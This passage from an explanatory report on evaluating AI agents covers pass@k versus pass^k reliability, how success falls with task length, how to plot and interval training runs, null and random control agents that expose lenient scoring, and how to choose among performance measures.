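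*RideWay* (2026) gave 24 models three attempts at each of 58 tasks. Models in the middle of the ranking succeeded at least once but not every time on 33 to 39% of the tasks, which is the gap between their pass@3 and pass^3 scores.

Khanal and colleagues studied how reliability changes with task length. They wrote 396 tasks in programming, web research and document processing, divided them into four groups by how long a person would need to complete them, and ran ten open models three times on each task. They also gave partial credit for completed subtasks. The table shows averages over the ten models.

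| Human time | Success on one attempt | Partial credit, programming | Partial credit, web research | Partial credit, documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 5 minutes | 76.3% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| 5 to 30 minutes | 59.8% | 0.59 | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| 30 minutes to 2 hours | 50.5% | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| Over 2 hours | 52.1% | 0.44 | 0.63 | 0.71 |

Programming scores fell by half, while document scores hardly changed. One reason is that the time a task takes a person poorly predicts how much work it takes an agent. Document tasks that take a person 45 to 60 minutes may need only 4 to 8 tool calls, while programming tasks that take a person just as long need 15 to 25.

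A ranking based on short tasks can also be wrong for long ones. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3 30B were about equal on the shortest tasks, at 74.7 and 75.8 percent, but scored 54.5 and 34.3 percent on the longest. Khanal and colleagues also report that GLM-4.5 Air dropped from first place to fourth. That claim is weaker, because the model led by one point on short tasks and a second table in the paper ranks it fourth on those tasks too.

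The study defines its reliability curve using pass^k, but its results by duration are success rates on one attempt, which don't show how consistently the models solved each task. If attempts are independent, an average success rate of 52.1 percent is compatible with any pass^3 from 14 to 52 percent. Khanal and colleagues argue that success fell faster than a constant error rate per step would predict. Their test assumes that tasks in the third group are about four times as long as those in the first, but the slight rise in success in the last group suggests that human time doesn't track the number of steps that closely.

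### Runs, intervals and test episodes

A plot of the average over several training runs should also show the individual runs. Patterson and colleagues draw 30 agents as separate lines, with the mean as a thick line on top. They also urge caution about dropping outliers. Animal researchers often exclude individuals that do badly because they know of genes that cause poor performance on particular tasks, but there is no comparable justification for excluding a training run.

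In *Is High Variance Unavoidable in RL?*, Bjorck, Gomes and Weinberger (2021) trained 40 agents on each of several simulated robot tasks. On the walking task, several agents had learned nothing after 500 episodes, and most of those learned nothing in the next 500 either. The other agents differed relatively little. The individual lines show one group that learned and another that didn't, but a shaded band around the mean would suggest a smooth spread of ability.

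Readers also need to know what a shaded band represents. A band of one standard deviation, which Bjorck and colleagues use, describes how much runs differ and doesn't shrink as runs are added. A confidence interval describes uncertainty about the mean and does shrink. Corcoll and colleagues shade the range from the worst run to the best. Their agent without a rule had a mean return of 3.77 and a standard deviation of 0.143 over three runs, which gives a 95 percent interval of

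$$3.77 \pm 4.30 \times \frac{0.143}{\sqrt{3}} = 3.77 \pm 0.36.$$

The multiplier is 4.30 instead of the usual 1.96 because three runs give a poor estimate of the standard deviation. Even so, the interval is far below the next agent's 6.74. The formula assumes a roughly bell-shaped spread, so it would be unreliable for the walking task.

More test episodes can't replace more training runs. Bjorck and colleagues show that with $R$ runs and $S$ test episodes per run, the variance of the mean score is

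$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{runs}}}{R} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{episodes}}}{RS},$$

where the first variance is between trained agents and the second between episodes of one agent. The standard errors below follow from their estimates for two tasks.

| Training runs | Test episodes per run | Standard error, walking | Standard error, reaching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 90 | 73 |
| 10 | 100 | 89 | 61 |
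| 20 | 10 | 63 | 51 |

Running ten times as many test episodes barely reduces the error on the walking task and reduces it by 16 percent on the reaching task, the noisiest of the five that Bjorck and colleagues examined. Doubling the number of training runs reduces the error by 29 percent on both tasks but takes much more computation.

This advice applies to questions about a training method. To measure how good one checkpoint is, the evaluator should add tasks and attempts, since further training runs are irrelevant. Developers often train a large language model agent only once, in which case an interval across test tasks doesn't measure whether a second training run would turn out as well.

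### Controls that expose skipping

One inexpensive way to check whether a score reflects work is to run an agent that does nothing and measure its score. Zhu and colleagues found that such an agent scored 38 percent on τ-bench's airline tasks.

Testing a random agent shows how much credit an agent can earn without understanding the task. *CogArena* (2026), a benchmark based on psychological experiments, includes a script that presses a random valid key on every trial. The researchers ran it ten times on each of ten tasks and scored it with the same code as the real agents. After an early run, they tightened, replaced or dropped four checks that random responses had passed too easily. In the later run, the script's pass rate was below 50% on every check. It still got full marks for completion because it always reached the end of the experiments, so a high completion score on this benchmark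 is not evidence of skill.

Rerunning an agent with tools or replies disabled shows how much it depends on them, as in the test that replaced every patient's reply with "Unknown". The evaluator should use the same tasks both times and count the ones whose result changes. Suppose an agent solves 60 of 100 tasks with its tools and 55 without them, because it fails 8 tasks it had solved and solves 3 it had failed. If the tools made no difference, a split at least as uneven as 8 to 3 would still occur about 23 percent of the time, so the 5-point drop would be weak evidence that the tools help.

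These controls catch faults in the scorer and the agent's strategy. Mistakes in the log need a different check, such as the step ledger.

### Choosing a measure

| Question | Measure | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| How much of a fixed list will the agent finish? | Completion rate | Hides cost and the harm from wrong attempts |
| Does the agent avoid hard tasks? | Attempt rate for each type of task | Can rise without any success |
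| How often do its attempts succeed? | Success rate on attempted tasks | Agents may attempt different tasks |
| How soon does it solve a task? | Survival curve | Depends on the limit and the reason for cutoffs |
| Can a user rely on it? | pass^k | Needs repeated runs, and can reward consistent inaction |
| Why did return change? | Episode length and reward per step | Doesn't show whether longer episodes are better |
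| Which skills are improving? | A curve for each task | Noisy |
| How much will it earn from an endless stream of work? | Reward per step | Falls when the agent takes on slower tasks |

The success rate on attempted tasks can be as misleading as reward per step. In the example, the rate is 100 percent while the agent skips the hard tasks, 50 percent when it tries them and fails, and 100 percent again once it succeeds. Two agents' success rates are comparable only on tasks that both attempted.

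Curves for single tasks show most directly what an agent has learned, but with six attempts per task the standard error can be 20 points. Averaging 100 such tasks reduces the error to 2 points. A good compromise is to plot averages for a few groups of tasks and fix the groups before training, so that a task doesn't change group when the agent masters it.

Reward per step should stay the main measure when work never runs out and the owner's earnings depend on throughput. The completion and attempt rates should still be reported with it, because they show whether a drop in reward per step comes from worse performance or from a decision to accept slower work. If accepting slower work is a mistake, the owner can tell the agent to decline it and use the new skill only on days when the queue is short.
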